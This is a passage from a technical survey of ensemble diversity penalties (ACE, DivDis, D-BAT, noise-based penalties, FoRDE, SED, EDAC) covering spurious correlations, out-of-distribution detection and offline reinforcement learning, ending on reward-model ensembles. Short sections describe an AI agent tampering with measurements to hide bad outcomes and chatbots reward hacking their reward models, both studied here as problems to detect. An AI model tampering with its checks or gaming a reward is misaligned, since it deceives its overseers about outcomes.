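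Training may not find the correct pair even if that pair has the lowest possible penalty, because other pairs can have it too. Ordinary training with no penalty also meets this condition. A low minimum is a safe but weak requirement, since heads that differ on a few odd inputs satisfy it as well as heads that have learned different features.

The experiments by Daniels and colleagues reflect this trade-off. They used six data sets with complete spurious correlation: a version of the square, two kinds of collage, Waterbirds, CelebA and the text task MultiNLI. They varied the conflict rate from 0.1 to 1 and measured how accurately the two heads had learned the two features. With an assumed minimum rate of 0.1, ACE beat the other methods at a conflict rate of 0.1 but became less accurate as the rate rose. With a minimum of 0.5, it beat them at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly below that,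 where the assumption was false. DivDis was most accurate at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as Benoit and colleagues had found.

D-BAT did badly at most rates, possibly in part because of its penalty weight, λ. Daniels and colleagues chose penalty weights without using labels from the new setting, which is realistic, but this gave D-BAT a λ of 0.1 or more on five of the six data sets. D-BAT's developers reported that values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² were effective. D-BAT also needs a first model that has learned one feature cleanly, and in some of these data sets neither feature is much easier to learn than the other.

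The original Waterbirds data, where the spurious correlation is incomplete, gave a similar picture. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 51.1 | 63.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 | 68.7 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| ACE, minimum 0.1 | 88.9 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| ACE, minimum 0.5 | 92.8 | 70.9 | 90.7 |

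ACE with the higher minimum learned the background much more accurately than DivDis did. On birds, the actual task, it led by three points in the worst group, which is well within the variation between runs. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6% when the researchers gave one head true background labels during training. This supports the view that D-BAT had lacked a clean first rule.

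The designers of these standard benchmarks balanced the unlabelled images, so the conflict rate is about 0.5. That rate suits DivDis and ACE's higher minimum. Images from an ordinary hospital or wildlife camera might contain far fewer conflicts.

### Can the data reveal the conflict rate?

Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to choose the minimum without labels. The user trains ACE several times with different minimums and records the loss on held-out labelled and unlabelled inputs. The loss should stay low while the minimum is below the true conflict rate, because the heads can satisfy the penalty. It should rise once the minimum exceeds the true rate, because the penalty then pushes the heads to disagree on inputs where both rules give the same label. The user picks the highest minimum before the rise.

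This gave a very strong signal on the two kinds of collage and a moderate one on Waterbirds and CelebA. The method needs many training runs, and someone has to decide how large a rise counts as a signal. The researchers set that threshold using the true conflict rates and test accuracy, so they have not shown that it works on a new data set.

They also tried ACE on a problem where they could estimate the conflict rate in advance. In measurement tampering detection, several measurements indicate whether an AI agent's actions led to a good outcome, and the agent may tamper with them to hide a bad one. On a trusted set of examples, the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" are completely correlated. In about 10% of the untrusted examples, the measurements look good but the outcome is bad. The agent never tampers when the outcome is good,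 so the two rules can conflict only in this way, and the researchers applied the penalty only to this kind of conflict.

They tested the methods on two benchmark data sets, with language models of 350 million and one billion parameters, and measured how well each method ranked real good outcomes above fake ones. ACE, with a minimum of 0.1, outperformed DivDis on both data sets, and both methods beat the simple baselines. The best method was an existing one that learns from cases where the measurements contradict one another, a sign of failed tampering. It scored 0.985 and 0.961, where 1 is perfect. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the first data set but was further behind on the second. ACE does not use those contradictions, so it might be more useful than the existing method against an agent that tampers skilfully enough to leave none.

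### Some disagreement losses do not maximise disagreement

Even with suitable unlabelled data, a penalty may fail to produce the disagreement it is meant to. The quantity of interest is usually a count:

λ × (share of unlabelled inputs where the new model contradicts the first) − (share of training inputs where it contradicts the labels)

Training cannot maximise this count directly because it changes in jumps and so gives no gradient. Researchers instead minimise a smooth loss, which is Bayes consistent if minimising it perfectly, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, also maximises the count. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that two published losses are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes. One comes from Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, who use disagreement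 to detect harmful data shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg use the other in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* to estimate how many errors a model could be making on new data.

The failure occurs on inputs that could appear in both the training data and the unlabelled data. Take a ten-class task and an input that the first model correctly labels "cat". Suppose that, after allowing for λ, agreement on this input counts half as much as disagreement. The new model should then choose something other than "cat". But the loss from Ginsberg and colleagues favours spreading probability evenly over the nine other classes, so at the minimum "cat" gets a probability of 1/3 and each other class gets 2/27, or about 0.07. The new model is less confident, but "cat" is still its top answer, so this input doesn't count as a disagreement.

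With this loss and ten classes, the model wrongly agrees whenever the weight of agreement is between 1/9 and 1 times the weight of disagreement. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the range is narrower, from 5/9 to 1. Neither loss causes wrong agreement on inputs that never occur in the training distribution, because nothing rewards agreement there.

Marchant and colleagues propose a replacement, −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the new model gives to the first model's answer. This loss lowers p without specifying where the rest of the probability should go. They present a proof that it is Bayes consistent for any number of classes, but their formula for its minimum casts doubt on that. In the cat example, the minimum again puts 1/3 on "cat" and leaves the other 2/3 free. If the model spreads that 2/3 evenly, it minimises the loss and still answers "cat". The guarantee therefore seems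 to need a further condition when there are more than two classes.

The new loss still worked better in practice. It reached a higher disagreement count than Rosenfeld and Garg's loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of data shift and model. In a test for harmful shifts in five-class heart disease data, with only ten new patients, it achieved an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for the loss from Ginsberg and colleagues. Marchant and colleagues did not use the loss to train a diverse ensemble, so it is unknown whether it would help members find intended features.

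The result matters less for the ensemble methods than the paper's title suggests. With two classes, all three losses are equivalent and consistent, and most tests of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE use two classes. The proof does not cover mutual information or D-BAT, although Marchant and colleagues note that D-BAT has no formal guarantee. D-BAT's penalty is the same as the proposed replacement when its first model is completely certain.

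### What to find out before training

The most important unknown is how often the first model will be wrong on the unlabelled inputs because of a spurious feature. The user can estimate this by training that model, labelling a random sample of the unlabelled inputs and counting its mistakes. With 100 labels, the estimate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. It will be too high if the model also makes mistakes for other reasons, such as blurred images, so it helps to inspect the errors. D-BAT suits an estimate near 1, and DivDis suits one near the rate expected from independent rules. In other cases, ACE is a more natural choice, with its minimum set safely below the estimate. Benoit and colleagues also suggest combining the D-BAT and DivDis penalties according to the estimated rate, or collecting unlabelled data with a more suitable rate.

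If the conflict rate is close to zero, the unlabelled data gives these methods little useful information. Labelled data from several settings can be an alternative, but it has a similar limit. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that if the spurious correlation does not vary between settings, identifying the intended feature can be impossible even with unlimited data.

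The user also needs a starting network that can learn the intended feature fairly easily. Nobody has shown how to predict which networks can do this, so the practical course is to try several and compare the best ensemble member from each on the labelled sample. Each comparison should use the final system's unlabelled data, because different data can reverse the ranking.

Finally, the unlabelled inputs should differ from the training data in as few irrelevant ways as possible. Suppose X-rays from a new hospital are all slightly darker than those in the training set. A second model could match the first model's predictions on bright images and reverse them on dark ones. It would fit every training label and disagree with the first model on every new image, which is all that D-BAT's penalty rewards, without learning anything about the disease. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE has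 this weakness too, and suggest adding a penalty that makes the network represent the two sets of images more similarly.

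## Does forced disagreement improve calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs?

A disagreement penalty can help an ensemble recognise unfamiliar inputs even when it fails to produce a better classifier. For example, a second model that reverses its answers on slightly darker X-rays has learned nothing about the disease, but its disagreement with the first model would still reveal that the X-rays came from a new source, and a doctor could then check them.

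Papers on ensembles often use "robustness" for three different goals, and a method can achieve one without the others. Accuracy under shift is the share of correct answers on changed inputs, such as blurred photographs. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Detection means giving unfamiliar inputs higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. Its AUC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

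A program that always gives 10% probability to each of ten equally common classes is perfectly calibrated, but it is right only a tenth of the time and cannot distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

An averaged prediction doesn't show why an ensemble is uncertain. Suppose two members' predictions for a photograph average to 50% "cow" and 50% "camel". If each member gave both labels 50%, the photograph may simply be ambiguous. If one was 99% sure of a cow and the other 99% sure of a camel, the training data were probably not enough to determine the answer.

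The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of Abe and colleagues' diversity terms, tells the cases apart. As the entropy of the average minus the members' average entropy, it is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0 in the first case and 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 in the second. Papers on detection usually call it mutual information, because it measures how much a prediction reveals about which member made it. (DivDis penalises a different mutual information, between two heads' answers across a batch.)

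Abe and colleagues found that disagreement in ordinary deep ensembles added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty. A disagreement penalty might make it more informative. Independent networks can agree on an unfamiliar input only because they all learned the same feature, and a penalty can separate their predictions there because no training label constrains them. This may not make the ensemble's answer more accurate, since at most one of two disagreeing members is right, but it improves detection if disagreement rises more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

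The effect on calibration depends on which inputs the ensemble members disagree on. Suppose an ensemble is 90% confident on blurred images but right on only 60% of them. If disagreement lowers its confidence to 70%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 10. But if disagreement also lowers its confidence from 90% to 70% on clear images, where it is right 90% of the time, the ensemble becomes underconfident on those images by 20 points.

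### Disagreement on random noise

Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, tried to confine disagreement to unfamiliar inputs by adding random-noise images to each training batch, one for every real image. Their method scales each member's raw class scores for a noise image to a vector of length 1. It then adds a penalty of −ln(1 − c²) for each pair of members, where c is the cosine between their vectors, to push the vectors toward being orthogonal. The real images contribute only to the ordinary loss.

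They compared this with three penalties that act on the training images: ADP, negative correlation learning and one based on the chi-squared distance between members' probabilities. Each ensemble had five ResNet-20 networks. The accuracy and calibration columns are for CIFAR-10, in per cent and percentage points respectively. The corrupted images have the highest of five levels of damage. The detection test used the ensemble's confidence as the score and took unfamiliar images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

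| Penalty | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, corrupted | Detection AUC, CIFAR-10 | Detection AUC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 54.3 | 2.3 | 17.0 | 0.980 | 0.798 |
| ADP | 93.3 | 54.9 | 3.2 | 12.6 | 0.965 | 0.804 |
| Negative correlation | 93.4 | 53.8 | 2.3 | 16.4 | 0.993 | 0.729 |
| Chi-squared | 93.4 | 54.2 | 2.3 | 17.1 | 0.983 | 0.834 |
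| Noise images | 93.3 | 57.9 | 2.2 | 13.4 | 0.982 | 0.919 |

No penalty improved accuracy on clean images. ADP had the lowest calibration error on corrupted images but was the worst at detecting unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-10. The noise penalty raised accuracy on corrupted images the most, and it improved detection on CIFAR-100 by far more than the variation between runs. However, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 72.6% to 70.8% and raised corrupted accuracy only from 30.0% to 30.6%.

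On CIFAR-100, ADP cut calibration error on corrupted images from 5.8 points to 3.2 but raised it on clean images from 5.5 to 12.8. Negative correlation learning was unstable at penalty weights above 0.00001, and even at that weight, accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images fell to 62.3%.

Calibration errors would probably be higher than these in a deployed system. Mehrtens and colleagues applied temperature scaling separately at each level of corruption and chose each temperature using labelled test images, which would not be available in advance for a new shift.

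Two networks trained with the noise penalty reached 56.9% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 54.3% for five independent networks, but were 1.5 points less accurate on clean images. In an ensemble whose members share nearly all their weights, the penalty reduced calibration error on corrupted images from 28.5 to 17.5 points and raised the AUC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.928 to 0.991. Applying the penalty only during the first three epochs brought no benefit, so different starting points alone do not explain the gains.

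### Repelling input gradients with a kernel

Another approach comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the members as samples from the range of networks that the data make plausible. Ordinary training pulls every sample towards a network that fits well. To keep them spread out, kernel repulsion adds a force that pushes similar members apart. Trinh and colleagues used this rule in their method FoRDE (first-order repulsive deep ensemble):

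θᵢ ← θᵢ + η [∇ log p(θᵢ | data) − ∇ log Σⱼ k(θᵢ, θⱼ)]

θᵢ is member i's weights and η is the step size. The first term is ordinary training, including weight decay. The second term reduces the kernel k, which measures similarity and is 1 for identical members and approaches 0 as they move apart. The derivation fixes the strength of the repulsion, so there is no λ to tune.

Earlier researchers had applied kernels to members' weights, which can differ without changing the output, or to predictions on training inputs, where repulsion conflicts with the labels. FoRDE compares input gradients instead. For each training example, it takes the gradient of the correct class's score and scales it to length 1. The kernel is the average over the batch of

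exp(−d²/2h)

where d² is a weighted sum of squared differences between two members' scaled gradients. With equal weights, d² = 2 − 2c, where c is the gradient cosine. The similarity therefore keeps falling as c drops below zero, so for two members the repulsion favours opposed gradients, unlike Ross and colleagues' squared cosine.

The bandwidth h adjusts during training so that two members at the median distance have a similarity of 1/M. Without this adjustment, the repulsion could fade once the gradients moved some way apart.

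The weights in d² determine which differences count. FoRDE's main version finds the directions in which the training images vary most and weights each direction by its variance. Because every scaled gradient has length 1, a member that becomes more sensitive in one direction must become less so in others. The weighting therefore pushes members to rely on large, common variations in the images. The table gives results for ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, with corrupted images averaged over all types and levels of damage:

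| What the kernel repels | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deep ensemble) | 81.8 | 54.3 | 5 |
| Weights | 81.7 | 54.2 | 6 |
| Predictions | 80.1 | 51.9 | 7 |
| Features | 82.1 | 54.8 | 6 |
| Gradients, equal weights | 82.1 | 54.1 | 5 |
| Gradients, weighted by variance | 81.4 | 56.1 | 5 |

Weighting by variance did not improve calibration. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.8 points but lowered it by 0.4 points on clean images. On TinyImageNet, accuracy on corrupted images rose only from 31.8% to 32.2%.

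With equal weights, the members still repelled each other's gradients but did no better than a deep ensemble on corrupted images, so the choice of directions matters more than separation itself. Trinh and colleagues also biased an ordinary ensemble toward high-variance directions in a similar way, by constraining its first-layer weights. Its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 78.1% to 78.7%, while FoRDE reached 80.5%. Most of the gain therefore seems to require both the bias toward these directions and the repulsion between gradients.

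Mixing the two weightings gave a better balance. On CIFAR-100, a mixed version scored 82.1% on clean images and 55.3% on corrupted ones. However, the researchers also compared mixtures on corrupted images, which would not be possible if the shift were unknown.

With a different network, ten FoRDE members matched or beat 30 independent ones on corrupted images. Each FoRDE member takes about three times as long to train, so the two ensembles take roughly the same time to train, but FoRDE needs only a third of the computation for each prediction.

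The evidence on detection is weaker. FoRDE's members disagreed more than a deep ensemble's both on images from unfamiliar data sets and on clean, familiar images. More disagreement on both does not necessarily make them easier to separate, and Trinh and colleagues did not report a detection AUC.

### Forcing disagreement at ImageNet scale

Rubinstein and colleagues needed no noise or other extra data for their ImageNet method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED). It uses the disagreement loss from D-BAT, which *Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability* also presents as a way to detect OOD inputs, but applies it to the training images with the weight

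image's loss / (mean loss of the batch)²

The image's loss and the batch's average loss are both calculated from the ensemble's combined prediction. Early in training, an image with a loss of 4 in a batch that averages 2 gets a weight of 1. Later, an image with a loss of 1 in a batch that averages 0.5 gets a weight of 4. The penalty therefore pushes members to disagree most on hard images, and the pressure grows as the ensemble's loss becomes a better indicator of which images are hard. Each step penalises only one random pair of members, which cut the time for a pass through the data from 585 seconds to 53 for an ensemble of five.

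To detect unfamiliar images, SED computes a diversity score by taking the highest probability any member gives to each class and adding these up over the classes. With five members, the score ranges from 1, when their predictions are identical, to 5, when each is certain of a different class. The next table compares this score with the confidence of the averaged prediction. All three detection columns give AUC, and the table's last two columns use photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes.

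| Ensemble and score | ImageNet accuracy | Severe corruption | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, confidence | 85.4 | 0.833 | 0.958 | 0.909 |
| Independent with varied settings, confidence | 85.5 | 0.861 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| D-BAT loss on drawings, diversity | 85.2 | 0.850 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| SED chosen for new classes, diversity | 82.9 | – | 0.977 | 0.941 |
| SED chosen for corruption, diversity | 1.0 | 0.894 | – | – |

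The ensemble that best detected corrupted images could hardly classify anything. Its five members predicted five different classes for almost every ordinary ImageNet photograph. Detection still worked because the diversity score was higher on severely corrupted photographs, averaging 4.46, than on ordinary ones, where it averaged 3.98. The ensemble would be useful only as a detector alongside a separate, accurate classifier. Adding it would take fairly little compute because SED retrains only the last two layers of a shared network.

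For new classes, SED lost less accuracy but also improved detection less. Compared with the plain D-BAT loss, it raised AUC by 0.006 and 0.002 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Rubinstein and colleagues picked each version by its detection on these same test sets, which favours SED. Other tables in their paper list an accuracy of about 85% beside nearly identical detection scores, apparently because the tables combine results from ensembles tuned for different goals.

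The choice of detection score mattered more than the choice of penalty. With SED members, detection on OpenImages was 0.941 using the diversity score, 0.915 using confidence and only 0.576 using mutual information. With independently trained members that differed only in random seed, it was 0.589 using the diversity score and 0.911 using confidence.

### Many heads on one network

Ensemble heads that share a frozen network start out with little diversity, so a penalty can add more. Separating the weights of such heads had barely changed their predictions, so Gillis and colleagues penalised correlations between the heads' activations instead. On a small network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, this improved calibration but worsened detection of unfamiliar inputs. Calibration error fell from 13.5 points with separated weights to 9.0, compared with 3.5 for a deep ensemble. The AUC for detecting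 images from the other five classes as unfamiliar fell from 0.644 to 0.591, and the AUC for house numbers fell from 0.679 to 0.605.

On a stronger ResNet-18, detection improved too, with AUC rising from 0.843 to 0.858 for photographs similar to the training data and from 0.892 to 0.912 for very different images, such as digits and textures. Calibration error fell from 4.4 points to 0.8. Gillis and colleagues conclude that extra diversity helps detection only when the shared features are good. If those features already confuse familiar and unfamiliar images, the heads can do little to separate them, however much the heads differ. When the penalty weight λ was eight times its best value, the two AUC figures dropped to 0.765 and 0.833, and calibration error rose to about 20 points.

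Simpler detectors did about as well or better. The original ResNet-18's confidence scored 0.859 and 0.909, almost exactly the same as the 32 penalised heads. A method that measures the distance from an image's features to those of the nearest training images scored 0.887 and 0.934. It has to store features for the whole training set, which the heads avoid, but it is a better first choice when detection is the main goal.

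In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the heads of spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses, to agree on clean satellite images and disagree on blurred copies. Each image had a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learned the correct labels of the clean images and, with λ = 0.3, increased the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions on the blurred ones.

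Blur was chosen after a test on five independently trained networks. Strong blur raised the networks' mutual information, a measure of their disagreement, from 0.023 to 0.288, while rotating the images by 90 degrees raised it only to 0.033. The penalty therefore amplifies disagreement where independent networks already tend to disagree.

Three transformer networks with five heads each, trained with the penalty, reached an AUC of 0.971 on UCM, a set of aerial photographs. Without the penalty, they reached 0.951, and five separate networks reached 0.948. Accuracy on the original task was between 98.3% and 98.4% in all three cases. With a convolutional network, the three AUCs were much closer, at 0.921, 0.913 and 0.918 in the same order.

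### Do the gains carry over to other kinds of shift?

Mehrtens and colleagues found that ensemble members trained to disagree on noise became better at detecting unfamiliar photographs. This is evidence that penalties for agreeing on noise or blur do more than teach the ensemble to recognise noise or blur. Their accuracy gain on corrupted images is harder to interpret, because the results average over 19 kinds of damage, including several kinds of pixel noise.

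When they replaced the noise with TinyImageNet photographs, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 54.5% to 52.0% in an ensemble whose members share early layers. That is about the same as with no penalty (52.3%). They suspect the reason is that a fixed pool of photographs offers less variety than newly generated noise. Another possible explanation is that the noise had helped partly because it resembled some of the test images.

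Rubinstein and colleagues varied the disagreement data at a larger scale, making members disagree either on drawings and other renderings or on photographs that are unusually hard to classify. With the D-BAT and DivDis penalties, the choice of data changed detection AUC by no more than about 0.004, but it could affect accuracy more. With DivDis, the ensemble classified 45.2% of the renderings correctly after its members disagreed on hard photographs, and only 41.8% after they disagreed on the renderings themselves. Making members disagree on the inputs they will later classify can reduce the accuracy of their averaged predictions.

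FoRDE's results also depended on the type of image damage. It beat a deep ensemble on all five kinds of blur but did worse than the deep ensemble on images with altered contrast, perhaps because low contrast weakens the large variations its members rely on. In a separate test using features from a pretrained vision transformer, FoRDE did better than the other ensembles on photographs from another source that showed the CIFAR-10 classes, so its benefit extends beyond artificial damage.

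The satellite experiments included a harder case, Global-Near, whose images come from the same satellites as the training data and show related kinds of land. These images differ from the training images more in content than in sharpness. Anumasa and colleagues found that the blur penalty raised AUC for the convolutional networks from 0.897 to 0.906 when mutual information was the score. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the networks trained with the penalty also accepted 39.5% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 36.0% without the penalty and 31.2% for five separate networks. A penalty that raises AUC can therefore still make a system accept more unfamiliar images at the threshold it uses.

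## Do diversity penalties help when a policy is optimised against the ensemble?

Scoring a policy, which is a model that chooses actions or writes answers, is harder for an ensemble than detecting unfamiliar photographs. A detector has no influence over which photographs it receives, whereas training adjusts the policy until it produces whatever the ensemble scores highly. If every member overrates the same bad action, the policy tends to find that action, which has the same effect as an unintended adversarial attack.

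Much of the research on this problem comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent such as a simulated robot learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. Neural networks called critics estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, and they have to extrapolate for actions missing from the record. A robot that could practise would try an overrated action and discover the mistake, but an offline agent can't try the action, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

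Suppose 100 untried actions are all worth 0, and a critic's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The policy will choose the action with the highest estimate, which will typically be about 2.5. Averaging ten critics with independent errors reduces the highest estimate to about 0.8. If all ten make the same errors, it stays at about 2.5.

### Scoring by the lowest estimate

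A more cautious system scores each action by the lowest of its critics' estimates. Critics roughly agree about recorded actions because they trained on them, so there the lowest estimate is close to the average. They usually disagree more about untried actions, which therefore lose more. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, call this method SAC-N, where N is the number of critics. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

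expected lowest estimate ≈ m − κσ

where κ is about 0.60 for 2 critics, 1.56 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.03 for 500. Going from 50 critics to 500 strengthens the caution by only about a third, while doubling the critics' disagreement doubles it. *UNIQ* (2026) puts the growth of κ at roughly √(2 ln N), and recommends spending computation on calibrating the caution instead of on more critics.

SAC-N beat earlier methods but sometimes needed a huge ensemble. It used 500 critics to learn from hopper-medium, a data set recorded from a one-legged robot controlled by a mediocre policy. An and colleagues found that performance was worse when the critics' gradients with respect to the action were more closely aligned.

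### How aligned action gradients hide overestimates

Suppose all the critics agree on the value of a recorded action. If the policy moves a small distance k away from it in direction w, critic j's estimate changes by about k(w·gⱼ), where gⱼ is that critic's gradient with respect to the action. The variance of the estimates is then

k² × variance of w·gⱼ across the critics

Suppose two critics have gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). They disagree about moves along the second axis, but a move of k along the first raises both estimates, and therefore the lower one, by 0.8k. If the true value falls in that direction, the critics' disagreement does not reveal the error, and optimisation pushes the policy that way because both estimates rise.

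An and colleagues prove that closely aligned gradients always leave such a gap. If the gradients have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of at least 1 − ε, there is a direction in which the variance is at most

k²ε(N − 1)/(dN)

where d is the number of action dimensions. With three dimensions, 50 critics and cosines of at least 0.9, the standard deviation in that direction is at most 0.18k.

Their remedy, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a cosine penalty to SAC-N. Each training step goes as follows:

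1. Take a batch of recorded actions, with the reward and the next state that followed each one.
2. Compute a target for each action by adding its reward to the discounted lowest estimate for the policy's next action. All the critics share this target.
3. Train every critic towards the target, while adding λ/(N − 1) times the sum of the gradient cosines over all pairs of critics.
4. Adjust the policy to choose actions with a higher lowest estimate.

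Unlike Ross and colleagues' squared cosine, this penalty keeps the sign of the cosine, so it is lowest when the critics' gradients, scaled to length 1, sum to zero. It can be calculated from that sum alone, so the computation needed to compare the gradients grows with the number of critics rather than the number of pairs.

Three critics in a two-dimensional action space could have gradients 120 degrees apart. Whichever way the policy moves from the recorded action, at least one critic's estimate falls by at least half the distance moved. This happens even when the move would be a real improvement, so a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

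The penalty does not guarantee such an even spread, because gradients also cancel if half point one way and half the opposite way. The critics would then still agree about every move perpendicular to that line. An and colleagues considered maximising the variance in the direction where it is smallest, which would rule this out, but judged that it would take too much computation.

### Fewer critics, and the effect of too large a penalty

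An and colleagues tested EDAC on 18 data sets of simulated robots walking, running and hopping. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert policy trained by trial and error. EDAC averaged 85.2 and SAC-N 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL, an earlier method that directly lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions.

The main gain was that EDAC used fewer critics. It used 50 on the hopper data sets, where SAC-N used 200 to 500, and 10 on the two-legged walker, where SAC-N used 20 to 100. On a third robot, the half-cheetah, both used 10. Using 50 critics instead of 500 cut the time for 1,000 training steps from 44 seconds to 31, and memory use from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes. Total training time may fall by less. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) found in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* that EDAC needed more steps and took about as long as SAC-N to reach its final score.

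An and colleagues also varied λ on the hopper data sets, keeping the number of critics at 50. Each data set's name describes the policy that produced it, and "replay" means everything a policy did while it was learning.

| Recorded behaviour | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 94.5 | 75.5 |
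| Expert | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.8 | 109.9 |
| Medium and expert | 46.9 | 103.8 | 110.7 | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Medium replay | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 100.2 | 20.6 |
| Full replay | 105.6 | 104.9 | 105.4 | 104.0 | 106.3 |

On the medium and expert data, the penalty raised performance from almost complete failure to expert level without any extra critics. No gradient penalty had an effect of this size in image classification. On the replay data, the penalty made no difference at moderate λ, probably because that data already covers many kinds of action.

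A large λ makes the policy too conservative. At λ = 5 the policy still did well on expert data, where staying close to the recorded behaviour is a good strategy, but its score on medium replay data fell to 20.6. On data from random behaviour, every positive λ hurt performance, and An and colleagues switched the penalty off for two of the three robots. Choosing λ separately for each data set is easy with a simulator, but someone who cannot try out the resulting policies would have to guess.

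Penalising agreement between the value estimates themselves did not work. On expert data for the walker, An and colleagues tried three strengths of a reward for critics that disagreed about the value of recorded actions. The weakest made the estimates grow without limit, and the stronger two raised disagreement on recorded actions almost as much as on random ones. None earned a total reward above 511, compared with 5,236 for EDAC. The gradient penalty lets critics agree on a recorded action while differing on nearby ones, as its supporters argue it should.

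### Replications, and a failure in mazes

*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists only two kinds of task in EDAC's original evaluation: walking robots and a simulated hand called Adroit. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) reimplemented EDAC and nine other methods in *CORL* and tested them more widely. Imitation copies the recorded actions, and ReBRAC penalises the policy for departing from them.

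| Tasks | Imitation | SAC-N | EDAC | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots (9 data sets) | 50.4 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 89.7 |
| Maze2d, simple mazes (3) | 1.1 | 141.3 | 82.6 | 96.8 |
| AntMaze, a four-legged robot in a maze (6) | 17.2 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Adroit, a robotic hand (12) | 48.2 | 12.4 | 18.8 | 59.4 |

The result on walking robots held up, although about seven of EDAC's nine points over SAC-N come from hopper-medium. EDAC did worse than SAC-N in the simple mazes and much worse than plain imitation on the hand tasks. In one of these, turning a pen after seeing a few human demonstrations, it scored 5.1, whereas An and colleagues had reported 52.1.

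More diversity probably would not fix the zeros in AntMaze. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that a shared cautious target can make the critics too optimistic. With shared targets, the program measures disagreement at each step and carries the penalties back through earlier steps. The penalties are weighted by how the networks generalise, and some weights can be negative. If penalties of 1 and 3 have weights of 1 and −0.5, the total is −0.5, which is a bonus. In 221 of 1,000 small simulations, at least one estimate gained such a bonus.

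If each critic instead learns from its own target, the method measures disagreement only at the end, and subtracting a standard deviation there cannot raise the estimate. Ghasemipour and colleagues train 64 critics this way and score actions by the mean estimate minus four or eight standard deviations. Their method scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two hardest AntMaze data sets, where the best earlier results they cite were 39.6 and 47.5. Otherwise identical ensembles with shared targets failed completely, whether they had 4 members or 64. The separate critics had no diversity penalty, so this is a strong result for independent training. But the experiment varied the targets and not the penalty, so EDAC's cosine term might still help critics that learn from separate targets.

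Nikulin and colleagues matched EDAC on the walking robots without any penalty, with both methods averaging 93.4 over nine data sets. They increased the number of recorded actions in each training batch from 256 to 10,000 and raised the learning rate to suit, which made disagreement on untried actions grow sooner. Hopper-medium was again the exception, and larger batches with 50 critics did not solve it. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network, solved it with 25 critics but lowered the score on a half-cheetah data set by almost 10 points. The penalty is therefore one of several ways to get enough caution from a small ensemble.

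In *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks*, Zheng (2025) added EDAC's penalty to a newer algorithm and reported faster and more stable learning. The method also added an ensemble and a gradually weakening pull towards the recorded actions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

### Diversified reward models for language models

Developers often train a chatbot in a similar way, adjusting it to score highly on a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

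Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built an ensemble of five reward models on one language model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the main network fixed and trains a pair of small matrices in each adapted layer. The researchers suspected that members with so much in common would be too alike, so they added a diversity term. It stacks the members' first matrices on top of one another and rewards a high value of

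nuclear norm / Frobenius norm

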